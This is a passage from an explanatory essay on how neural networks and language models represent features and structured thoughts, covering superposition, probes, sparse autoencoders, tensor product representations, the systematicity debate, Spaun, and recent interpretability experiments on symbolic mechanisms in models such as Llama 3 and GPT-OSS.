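A language model needs to represent far more features than it has units in a layer. It can do this because any one text involves only a few of those features.

A neural network can represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. For example, two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we multiply each unit's activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and add the products. If only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A unit that turns negative totals into zero would output zero for those two. If the first two features are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only when few features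 are active at once.

Garg and colleagues showed that if a layer represents *m* possible features, with at most *k* active at once, a number of units proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to read them all with small errors. Doubling the number of possible features adds only a fixed number of units, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the units needed. They also proved that no arrangement can do much better if later layers must read the features by weighted sums. More complicated decoding would need fewer units, but a network cannot easily do that in a single step.

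Superposition explains why inspecting single units often reveals little. One unit may contribute to hundreds of unrelated features.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen feature from a network's activations, without changing the network. To look for sentiment, for example, they record the activations for many labelled reviews, find the weighted sum that best separates positive reviews from negative ones, and test it on new reviews.

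Whether a probe finds a feature depends on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers asked whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. So when a probe fails, the network may still represent the information, but in different categories from the ones researchers tested.

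A sparse autoencoder does not need anyone to choose the feature first. It is a second network that converts the activations **x** into a much longer list of features **f**, then tries to rebuild **x** from that list. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

where **x̂** is the rebuilt version and no *f*ᵢ can be negative. The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises active features, so most of them stay at zero for any given text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label. In a small language model they found a feature for words beginning with "w", and in 2024 a team at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet.

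This method can discover features nobody expected, but it assumes the linear hypothesis, so it cannot be used to test it. It will describe activations as a sum of directions even if the network organises them in some other way.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features seem to have another shape. Lee and colleagues report work from 2025 in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two older language models, represented the days of the week as points around a circle. A circle suits the days because they repeat. It puts Sunday next to Monday, when a straight line would put them at opposite ends, and it makes "two days later" always a turn of about 103 degrees. Other researchers found that several models represent numbers on a spiral when adding.

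These results refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. They are weaker evidence against a looser version, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions are enough to locate any point on it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that an angle can also carry meaning, as long as a feature's intensity still grows linearly.

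The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions, is well supported but almost impossible to refute. Even similar features can differ in whether they are represented linearly. In two models, researchers found linear representations of relations that come up often in text, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about linear representation means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

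### Does the network use the feature?

A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. If reviews that praise a film also tend to be longer, a probe could predict sentiment fairly well from activations that record only length. Even if the activations do record sentiment, later layers might not use it.

To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. This is called a causal intervention. When the Anthropic team strengthened a language model's Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model began to bring up the bridge in its answers. A probe could not have shown this effect, because it reads activations without changing them.

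Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, combined several kinds of intervention. They gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word, here "moon". With one worked example in the prompt, Llama-3.1 70B, a model from 2024, was right 75% of the time. With 24 examples it was right 88% of the time. In its middle and later layers, the researchers found a set of directions in which the relations between concepts stayed similar from one layer to the next. They then tested whether the model relied on these directions:

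1. **Patching.** They spoiled part of the prompt, which made the right word less likely. They then ran the spoiled prompt again, but restored the activations along the chosen directions to the values they had with the intact prompt. If "moon" becomes likely again, those directions carried the missing information.
2. **Ablation.** They removed the activity along these directions and left the rest. If performance collapses, the model needs them.
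3. **Isolation.** They kept only the activity along these directions. If performance survives, they hold enough information for the task.

Almost any large disturbance can harm a network, so the researchers made the same changes along random directions for comparison. They concluded that the model works out its answers using the directions it had formed.

They also took the difference between two concepts from a prompt with one set of examples and added it to the activations for a prompt with different examples, to see whether the answer would shift from one concept to the other. I find this kind of test the most convincing because random damage is unlikely to produce the particular wrong answer the hypothesis predicts.

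Interventions can still mislead. If a network stores the same information in two places, removing one copy may have no effect, even if the network normally uses that copy. Adding too much of a feature can also push the activations to values that never occur in ordinary use, so the network's response may reveal little about how it usually works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the direction for a feature can drift between layers or languages, so a result may hold only in the layer or language where researchers found it.

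## Can a pattern of numbers hold a structured thought?

If a network represents words as directions and a sentence as the sum of those directions, the sum does not preserve how the words fit together. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, −1) and "chase" is (2, 2). Then "cats chase dogs" is (1, 2) + (2, 2) + (3, −1) = (6, 3). "Dogs chase cats" is also (6, 3), because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Using a thousand numbers for each word would not help. The same thing happens in vision, where a red square beside a blue circle gives the same sum as a blue square beside a red circle.

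To represent a structured thought, a network has to record which filler occupies which role, such as which animals are doing the chasing, as well as which fillers are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

The simplest solution is to give each role its own group of units. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units for seven neighbouring letters. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988), Smolensky pointed out two drawbacks of such designs. A network with seven groups has no room for an eighth letter. It also has to learn about each letter seven times, because a "t" in one group has nothing in common with a "t" in the next.

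### The implementation dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that even a good solution to the binding problem would not make neural networks a rival to the language of thought. If a network's states have no parts, the network cannot explain systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If its states do have parts and it processes them according to their arrangement, then it is a symbol system and the units are only its hardware. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, called such a network "at best, an implementation architecture" for a language of thought.

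Fodor and Pylyshyn held that psychology should study the states that represent the world and the processes that operate on them, so a theory of the hardware would not be a theory of thinking.

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn's detailed argument concerned a network in which a single unit stands for each concept, and they extended it to distributed representations in only a few lines. But if the argument covered every network, it would also cover networks that run a symbol system, and everyone agrees that those can have structured states. Fodor and Pylyshyn would need to make an exception for them, and the same exception might apply to other networks. This showed that the argument was incomplete, but Chalmers still needed an example of a network it doesn't apply to.

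### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky developed his solution, the tensor product representation, partly as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each filler has a vector and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a grid of products called their tensor product. We then add the grids for all the pairs:

**s** = **f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + … = Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ

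Here **f**ᵢ is a filler, **r**ᵢ is its role, and **s** represents the whole structure. To encode "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb for now, let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6). The first row of the grid for cats as subject is 1 × (0.6, 0.8), and the second is 2 × (0.6, 0.8).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
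| dogs ⊗ object | (2.4, −1.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | (3.0, −1.0) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| "dogs chase cats" | (2.6, 1.8) | (1.0, −2.0) |

The two sentences now have different representations. To find the subject of the first one, we multiply each row by the subject vector, entry by entry, and add the products:

- First row: 3.0 × 0.6 + (−1.0) × 0.8 = 1
- Second row: 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2

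The answer is (1, 2), which is "cats". Multiplying by the object vector in the same way gives (3, −1), which is "dogs". For the reversed sentence, multiplying by the subject vector gives (3, −1).

The answers are exact because the role vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying the subject vector by itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the subject's filler comes back unchanged. Multiplying it by the object vector gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the object's filler disappears.

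Smolensky showed that retrieval can be exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, even if the role vectors are not at right angles. If the subject vector were (1, 0) and the object vector (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by the subject vector would return a mixture of the two animals. But multiplying by (1, −0.75) would return exactly "cats", because its dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector.

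With only two numbers per role, a third role can't be independent of the first two, so the example left out the verb. Three numbers per role would allow for the verb, but the sentence would then take six numbers instead of four. If we added the verb while keeping two numbers per role, each reading would contain a little of the wrong filler. The code therefore gets gradually less accurate as it fills up, whereas NETtalk's seven groups work perfectly until all seven are in use.

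Smolensky also found that the 1986 past-tense network already used a code of this kind, because its units for three neighbouring sounds in effect held products of the sounds' features. Researchers have since found close approximations to tensor products in some trained networks.

### Thoughts inside thoughts

A filler can itself be a structure. In "mice know that cats chase dogs", the filler for what the mice know is the whole grid for "cats chase dogs". Binding that grid's four numbers to a two-number role produces eight numbers. Adding another level, as in "owls doubt that mice know that cats chase dogs", produces 16.

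If each word has *n* numbers and each role has *m*, a word at depth *d* needs *n* × *m*ᵈ numbers. With 100 numbers per word and 10 per role, a word needs 1,000 numbers at depth one, 10,000 at depth two and 10 million at depth five. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, notes that a network of fixed size can still represent larger structures, as long as interference between them is acceptable.

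Tony Plate proposed a more economical code in 1991, called holographic reduced representations. It combines a filler and a role into a vector of the same length as each of them, using an operation called circular convolution:

*c*ₖ = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *r*₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎

where positions that run off one end of the vector wrap round to the other. This amounts to adding up the tensor product's grid along its diagonals. For "cats chase dogs", the diagonals of the grid add up to 3.0 + 2.2 = 5.2 and −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6. The whole sentence is now (5.2, −0.6), no longer than a single word, so it can go straight into a larger sentence as a filler. "Dogs chase cats" becomes (0.6, 2.8), so the code still distinguishes the two.

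The disadvantage is noise, because four numbers have become two and cannot be recovered exactly. In this small example, we can read the subject by convolving the sentence with the subject vector, which gives (2.6, 3.8). This is not the vector for any word, so the system picks the nearest from a list of possible fillers, a step that Plate called clean-up. If the list contains only the two animals, the nearest is "cats", at a distance of 2.4, compared with 4.8 for "dogs".

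The same steps fail on the reversed sentence, giving (2.6, 2.2), which is also nearer to "cats" although the subject is "dogs". Two numbers are far too few, so practical systems use hundreds. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so most of the noise cancels out. But each extra pair in the sum and each level of nesting adds noise, so there is always a limit to how much the vector can reliably hold.

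### Spaun

*A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012) describes Spaun, a brain model that uses this method of binding. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith built it with six colleagues. Spaun has 2.5 million simulated neurons, which communicate by brief spikes as real neurons do. It receives images of 28 by 28 pixels and writes its answers with a simulated arm.

Spaun's representations are "semantic pointers", compressed vectors that other parts of the system can expand. When Spaun sees a handwritten 2, its visual system reduces the 784 pixels to a much shorter vector, which it maps onto the vector for the concept TWO. To write the digit, its motor system expands a vector into commands for the arm. The name comes from programming, where a pointer is a short address that leads to a larger store of data. Similar things have similar semantic pointers, so a semantic pointer,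 unlike an ordinary address, also carries some information about what it leads to.

To remember the list 4, 2, 7, Spaun binds each digit to its position and adds the results:

memory = FOUR ⊛ P1 + TWO ⊛ P2 + SEVEN ⊛ P3

where ⊛ is convolution and P1 to P3 are vectors for the positions. It recalls the list by unbinding one position at a time. Like people, it remembers the first and last items best. When Eliasmith's team compared 40 simulated participants with human averages for lists of different lengths, 17 of the 22 human averages fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals.

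Recalling lists was one of eight tasks Spaun could perform. It could also copy a digit in the style of the original, recognise digits, learn which of three options brought the most reward, count, answer questions about a list, and complete two types of pattern. It recognised 94% of unfamiliar handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people.

In one pattern task, Spaun received examples such as "0 0 7 4 becomes 7 4" and "0 0 2 4 becomes 2 4", and had to produce the result for "0 0 1 4". The task requires treating the third position as a slot that any digit can fill. Spaun solved it without changing any connection weights, although an earlier critic had argued that no neural architecture of the time could do it as fast as people. The other pattern task, with items such as "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?", was modelled on an intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices. Spaun's adjusted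 score was 88%, and people score 89% on the comparable questions in the real test. This comparison is loose because those questions use abstract figures instead of digits.

Spaun could switch between these tasks in any order, but it could not learn a new one. Its concepts were mostly the digits 0 to 9, it could not move its eyes, and it lacked many brain areas. SciTechDaily reported that a computer took hours to simulate one second of its activity. Spaun is good evidence that neurons could bind fillers to roles by convolution, but weak evidence that real brains do, because the researchers chose the operation themselves and calculated most of the connection weights directly instead of letting the model learn them.

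### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin denied that tensor products escape the dilemma. Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" also writes "cats", so the word is physically present and can have effects, such as matching the same word in another sentence. But the vector for cats, (1, 2), appears nowhere in the grid with rows (3.0, −1.0) and (0.4, 2.2). On their view, an absent part cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain why thought is systematic.

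They added that a vector has no unique set of parts. The same grid is also the sum of (1, 0) ⊗ (3.0, −1.0) and (0, 1) ⊗ (0.4, 2.2), and none of these vectors represents a cat or a dog. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replied that one can also cut the sentence "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A symbolic machine finds the words because its designers built it to use the spaces, and a tensor product network finds the fillers because its connections multiply by the role vectors.

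That reply deals with uniqueness but does not show that the parts have effects. We can show this with a causal intervention. Suppose "mice" is (2, 0). To replace cats with mice, we add (mice − cats) ⊗ subject to the grid, which gives the rows (3.6, −0.2) and (−0.8, 0.6). The subject vector now returns (2, 0), and the object vector still returns "dogs". All four numbers have changed, but only the subject is different. Similarly, the notes of a chord add up to a single sound wave, and although no stretch of the wave belongs to one note alone, leaving out a note changes the sound.

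So the filler affects what happens, even though it has no place of its own. Smolensky himself was more cautious. In his later work, he treated the activations as the only causes and said the symbolic structure explains systematicity "acausally". In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) compared this to the offer of a free lunch.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, argued that tensor products do have syntactic parts, and that the language of thought hypothesis never required the machinery of traditional symbolic programs. If he is right, Smolensky discovered a new way to build a language of thought, and defenders of the hypothesis could welcome tensor products. Still, few people changed sides. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major defender of the symbolic view had conceded in print that networks had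 met the challenge.

### Possible or guaranteed?

Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection that would apply even if the parts were real. They granted that an engineer could wire a network so that it can represent "John loves the girl" if and only if it can represent "the girl loves John". But an engineer could just as easily wire one that links the first thought to an unrelated thought, such as one about *The Last of the Mohicans*. They wanted a theory in which systematicity is a law.

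Guarini answered that they had chosen the wrong target. The term "neural network" covers too many designs for being one to guarantee anything. In a tensor product network, by contrast, any filler can go with any role because the multiplication works the same way for all of them. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, pointed out that human brains would not be systematic either if they were wired differently. He argued that we need to explain why brains develop the right wiring across a wide range of childhoods, and admitted that nobody had explained this for networks.

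Symbolic theories face much the same difficulty. A programmer could write a grammar in which JOHN can only be a subject, and the result would still be a symbol system. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later argued along these lines that neither side had explained systematicity. This seems right, because both sides can describe a systematic machine but have to add an assumption to rule out unsystematic ones.

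### The same cats in both roles

Critics have also objected that tensor products lose the independence of role and filler. A sentence uses the same word for cats whether they chase or are chased. In the worked example, cats as subject have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), while cats as object have (0.8, −0.6) and (1.6, −1.2). Multiplying the matching entries of these two grids and adding the products gives zero, so by this measure the two grids have nothing in common.

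A unit that computes a weighted sum of the grid could learn that cats are furry from sentences in which cats are the subject, but that training would have no effect when cats appeared as the object. If the role vectors were more alike, some of the knowledge would carry over, but the roles would be easier to confuse. Holographic codes have a similar problem, because convolving one filler with two unrelated roles usually gives dissimilar vectors.

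The network can regain independence by unbinding first. Both roles then return the same (1, 2), so a later layer can apply what it has learned about (1, 2) in either case. But as Chalmers acknowledges, a network that must take a structure apart before doing anything else with it is essentially implementing a symbol system.

Some operations do not need this step. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats", we can multiply the whole grid by another one, with the rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96), which swaps the subject and object roles. Under ordinary matrix multiplication, the rows (3.0, −1.0) and (0.4, 2.2) become (2.6, 1.8) and (1.0, −2.0), exactly the grid for the reversed sentence. This works for any pair of animals, and the network never extracts either of them.

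Chalmers tested whether a network could learn an operation of this kind. He used a code devised by Jordan Pollack, in which a network learns to compress a sentence's grammatical tree into 13 numbers and to reconstruct the tree from them. He compressed 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John". A second network, trained on 75 pairs, learned to convert the compressed active sentences directly into compressed passive ones. It converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly. Another network, trained to convert passive to active, was equally successful.

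The second network could not have done this by memorising pairs, so it must have been sensitive to the structure hidden in the 13 numbers. This counters the claim that only explicit parts can support such processing. But the test was easy, because each position in a sentence had only five possible words and the network trained on more than half of all possible sentences. Chalmers himself said that people do not learn the passive in this way, and offered the experiment only as proof that such a network can exist.

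### Does implementation matter?

In Smolensky's proposal, symbols usefully describe the information in a network, but the network processes that information by satisfying many weak constraints at once. To interpret a sentence, for example, a network would use grammar, word meanings and context together, instead of applying one rule after another. He preferred this to networks that merely implement symbol systems, which he expected to be faster and to cope better with broken hardware, but to be as brittle as the programs they ran.

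Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, took the opposite approach, accepting that networks implement symbolic processes but arguing that networks still matter to psychology. Neurons are slow, and some researchers had estimated that the brain can take only about 100 sequential steps per second. One way to add two numbers is to move 1 from the second to the first repeatedly until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, yet most people know the answer in under a second. Even if the brain could take 10,000 steps in that time, people could not be using this method. Facts about the brain's hardware can therefore rule out theories about the procedures people use.

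The hardware can also affect which mistakes people make. If a symbolic program gives "peach" and "apricot" arbitrary codes, damage to the code for "peach" may leave nothing usable. In a distributed code the two fruits have similar patterns, so a damaged "peach" may turn into "apricot", a more human mistake. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied to such examples that a symbol system can let continuous quantities in the hardware decide which rule to apply. Chater and Oaksford thought this reply conceded the point, because the rules alone could then no longer explain the system's behaviour. ACT-R supports their view, since it needs its numerical activations to predict which facts people recall and how long they take.

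Chater and Oaksford's more ambitious example was everyday reasoning. If Fred walks past the window at nine, he is probably going to buy a newspaper, unless it is Christmas Day, or he is already carrying one, or someone is mugging him. A symbolic program needs a rule for each exception, and the exceptions never end. Chater and Oaksford suggested that distributed networks could do better, because they extend what they learn to similar things and can still store exceptions, as the nine-input network did with spaniels and poodles. That result is suggestive, but Fred's case is very different, because his exceptions depend on what is happening around him as well as on whom he resembles.

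Whether a network merely implements a symbol system therefore depends partly on how well a symbolic description predicts its behaviour. Guarini counts a network as an implementation only if the symbolic description is complete and precise. He denies that tensor product networks meet this condition, because they do not process parts as a symbolic machine does. But if a network's roles are at right angles and it only stores and retrieves sentences, the description "it returns the subject" is always correct. With the two-number holographic code, the same description is right about "cats chase dogs" but wrong about "dogs chase cats", and we can explain the difference only by looking at the numbers.

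## Do trained networks develop symbols of their own?

Smolensky, Plate and Eliasmith designed the codes that their networks use to bind fillers to roles, but a language model has to develop any such code during training. If language models do develop variables, or separate codes for roles and fillers, then networks can acquire something like symbols by learning. Researchers have recently found several mechanisms that fit this description, and have tested them by changing the networks' internal states.

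### One pattern in Llama 3

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the meanings of words don help. Each prompt gives two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "lamp river lamp, seven cloud seven, fork moon …". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "fork". If it were ABB, as in "lamp river river", the answer would be "moon". The researchers chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on which words usually go together. Llama3-70B, an open model from 2024, answered correctly 95% of the time. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

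Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers. At the second "lamp", a head's query matches the key at the first "lamp". In many heads, the value that comes back would carry information about the word. Here it mainly carries the word's position, "first in this example". The output therefore means something like "same as the first item", which is the variable A. The second "seven" gets a similar code, although the two words have nothing in common.
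2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the third item of each complete example and collect its variable. The model now has a prediction that the next item will be an A, but not yet a word.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers. These heads attend to the item that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, and copy the word found there, "fork". Programmers call this step dereferencing, which means using a variable to fetch the value stored under it.

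To test the first stage, the researchers used pairs of prompts that have the same answer under different rules. They paired the prompt above with "river lamp lamp, cloud seven seven, moon fork …", which follows ABB. Both prompts have "lamp" and "seven" as their third items, and the right answer to both is "fork". The researchers recorded the output of the symbol abstraction heads at those items in the second prompt and inserted it at the same places in the first. If the heads carried only words, this should change nothing. If they carried variables, the model should now follow the rule "repeat the second item" and move towards "moon", which is wrong for both original prompts. The model did move towards "moon", both in this test and when the researchers inserted the output of the symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt.

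Retrieval heads should carry the word itself. To test this, the researchers paired prompts with the same pattern but the last two words swapped. Inserting the heads' output from one prompt into the other shifted the answer to the other word. When they disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers did comparable damage only when almost every head was disabled.

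Earlier work had found simpler "induction heads", which continue a sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. That would not help with "fork moon", because neither word has occurred before. The scores that identify the two kinds of head correlated at only 0.13, so Llama3-70B appears to use different heads for variables and for literal repetition.

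Unlike the variables in a computer program, these variables are not perfectly abstract. The codes for two A's were more alike when both stood for the same word, so they keep some information about the word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

### Binding identifiers

Suppose a user tells a language model that Alice is friendly and Bob is tall, then asks about Bob. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) describes a mechanism for such cases, which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt identified in 2024. The model adds one vector, called a binding identifier, to its representations of both "Alice" and "friendly", and a different one to its representations of "Bob" and "tall". To answer the question, it looks up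 the identifier attached to "Bob" and retrieves the attribute with the same identifier.

Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one sum for the whole sentence. An identifier is unrelated to the content of the items it links and only has to match between them. This makes it more like a temporary variable than a role such as "subject", which has the same meaning in every sentence.

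### An equation in place of a representation

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues published a much broader test. Their hypothesis was that networks which need to represent structure settle on something close to Smolensky's tensor products, in which each filler is multiplied by its role and the products are added. Their method, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Record the vector **e** that a trained network produces for each of many inputs. In their first example, the network had learned to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of it compresses the list into 64 numbers, and the other half writes out the reversed list from those numbers.
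2. Choose the fillers and roles, here the letters and their positions. Then find the filler vectors **f**, the role vectors **r** and the constants **W** and **b** that bring this equation as close as possible to **e**:

   **e** ≈ **W**(Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

3. Discard the real **e**, give the second half of the network the result of the equation instead, and count how often it still writes the right list.

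Training is unlikely to produce a code as tidy as one a person would choose, and **W** and **b** allow for this. Suppose A, B and C are coded as 1, 2 and 3, so the pair CA is (3, 1). If **W** turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*), then CA becomes (4, 2), BA (3, 1), CB (5, 1) and BB (4, 0). The letters are no longer visible in the numbers, but changing the first letter from C to B always subtracts (1, 1), whatever the second letter is. DISCOVER looks for regularities of this kind.

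If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. A network could easily lack such regularities. Roles counted from the left fitted the reversing network poorly, but with roles that record each letter's position from both ends, the network still reversed at least 99.98% of lists correctly in each of ten training runs. McCoy and colleagues also tried the kind of role that Rumelhart and McClelland had used for the past tense in 1986, in which a letter's role is its two neighbours. This gave the equation 729 roles instead of 21, but it did worse, so the good fit of the two-ended roles is not due simply to having more numbers to adjust.

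Average accuracy with positions counted from both ends was at least 97.3% across four kinds of network and three list tasks. The researchers also trained networks to alphabetize letters, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, and an equation that ignored order now fitted reasonably well. Networks seem to develop a structured code when it helps them do their task.

Because the experimenters choose the roles, the equation may contain more structure than the network does. Roles that specify position from both ends would fit perfectly even if the network encoded position only from the left. The method tests for a family of codes that multiply fillers by roles and add the results. It can't identify the exact code within that family, since Plate's holographic code is also a special case of this equation.

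### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues began with the vector at the full stop, which can draw on every word before it. They studied seven open models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. These networks always correctly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", so the vector must record who helped whom. They usually reproduced more than 85% of short lists word for word, and more than half of the longer sentences.

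When the researchers supplied the equation's result instead, with the roles subject, verb and object, the reconstructions of the simple sentences were still perfect for all seven models. This is weak evidence for grammatical roles, because the subject of these sentences is always the second word. In the longer sentences, where a word's position doesn't determine its grammatical role, roles based on word order fitted considerably better than roles based on syntax. That might have been because the separate network had to write the words in order, so the researchers trained new ones to write out the sentence's grammatical tree. Word order still fitted better. The code at the full stop resembles a numbered list of words more than a diagram of a sentence. A numbered list does have roles and fillers, but linguists usually mean more than that by sentence structure.

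### Editing a question inside GPT-OSS

Those experiments used a new network to read the full stop's vector, so they show what the vector contains but not whether the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on GPT-OSS, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it six tasks: short sums such as 7 + (−6) × 3, logic problems with two premises, predicting the output of a small Python program, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. For each prompt, they replaced the model's own vectors, at every token and in all 25 layers, with vectors calculated from equations, and GPT-OSS had to answer from these.

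In the best equations, the vector at each token stores that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" also contains "spy", in a role that means roughly "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". With these equations, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Equations that stored only one token at each position did worse. The substitution covers only GPT-OSS's representation of the question, and its own layers still work out the answer as it writes.

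The equation also makes it possible to change one part of a question and leave the rest alone. To turn a 3 into an 8, the researchers subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, wherever the equation implied that the model stored it. They then checked whether GPT-OSS answered the altered question. They tried 31 kinds of edit, including these:

| Edit | Success rate |
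|---|---|
| Change a number, as from −2 + 3 × (−4) to −2 + 8 × (−4) | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list in a program to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

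The average over all 31 was 90.3%, so some of the others must have worked less well.

The researchers tested whether moving an adjective changes its grammatical position or only its place in the word order. They compared edits that make the same change to the order but different changes to the grammar. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth, out of the phrase about the subject and into the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move also takes it from fifth place to eighth, but from the object into a phrase that describes the object. If only order mattered, the vector for one edit would work just as well on the other sentence. Edits worked 94–100% of the time on the sentences they were meant for. They mostly failed on the other sentences, though with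 relative clauses some worked as often as 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS represents grammatical positions, at least while carrying out a grammatical task, but it does not keep them entirely separate from word order.

McCoy and colleagues also edited only the vectors at the target word, leaving its traces at later words unchanged. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at the word itself, and its role across much of the sentence.

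### Is it the same "cats" in both roles?

None of this would satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn if the network had unrelated codes for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The equation can fit such a network too, if its vectors are long enough to give each pair a separate code. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network with a random code for every pair. DISCOVER fitted that network well, even though the network contained no systematic binding.

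They therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the equation. For the letter networks, for example, they fitted it on lists without C in third place, then tested it on lists with C there. To succeed, the equation must combine what was learned from C in other places with what was learned from other letters in third place. If the network had a separate code for each pair, the other pairs would give no information about the missing ones, and the best strategy would be to put the leftover letters into the empty places at random. That gives the right arrangement half the time with two missing pairs, a sixth of the time with three and a twenty-fourth with four. DISCOVER failed this test completely on the network with random codes but succeeded on a network that the researchers had built from tensor products.

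It also succeeded on the codes for the full stop in all seven language models, except in some first layers, and on five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. In the runs that the researchers used to tune the method, with two pairs missing, accuracy was 94% for logic problems, 100% for the program and language tasks, and 43% for arithmetic, where guessing would give 50%. McCoy and colleagues do not explain why arithmetic was the exception. The ten digits may provide too few examples to work out a regularity. Or GPT-OSS may really store some digits differently in different places, in which case the good fit in arithmetic would not be evidence of symbols.

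For the other five tasks, the codes for a word in different roles have enough in common to predict the code for a word-role pair that the researchers left out when fitting the equation. Brain scans of people reading "the truck hit the ball" could not provide this kind of evidence. But GPT-OSS's training data probably included these pairs, so the test does not show how well the model handles new combinations.

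### Varied training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so it is hard to tell which features of their training produce these codes. In November 2026, Li and Webb reported training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but not the other two kinds of head. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the representations of the two candidate words, so that the right one ended up where the output layer reads.

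To test for variables, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third item over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the first average from the activations at that item and added the second. No word in the prompt had changed, so a network that relied on a variable should now give the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which it did. It depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

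| What the researchers varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
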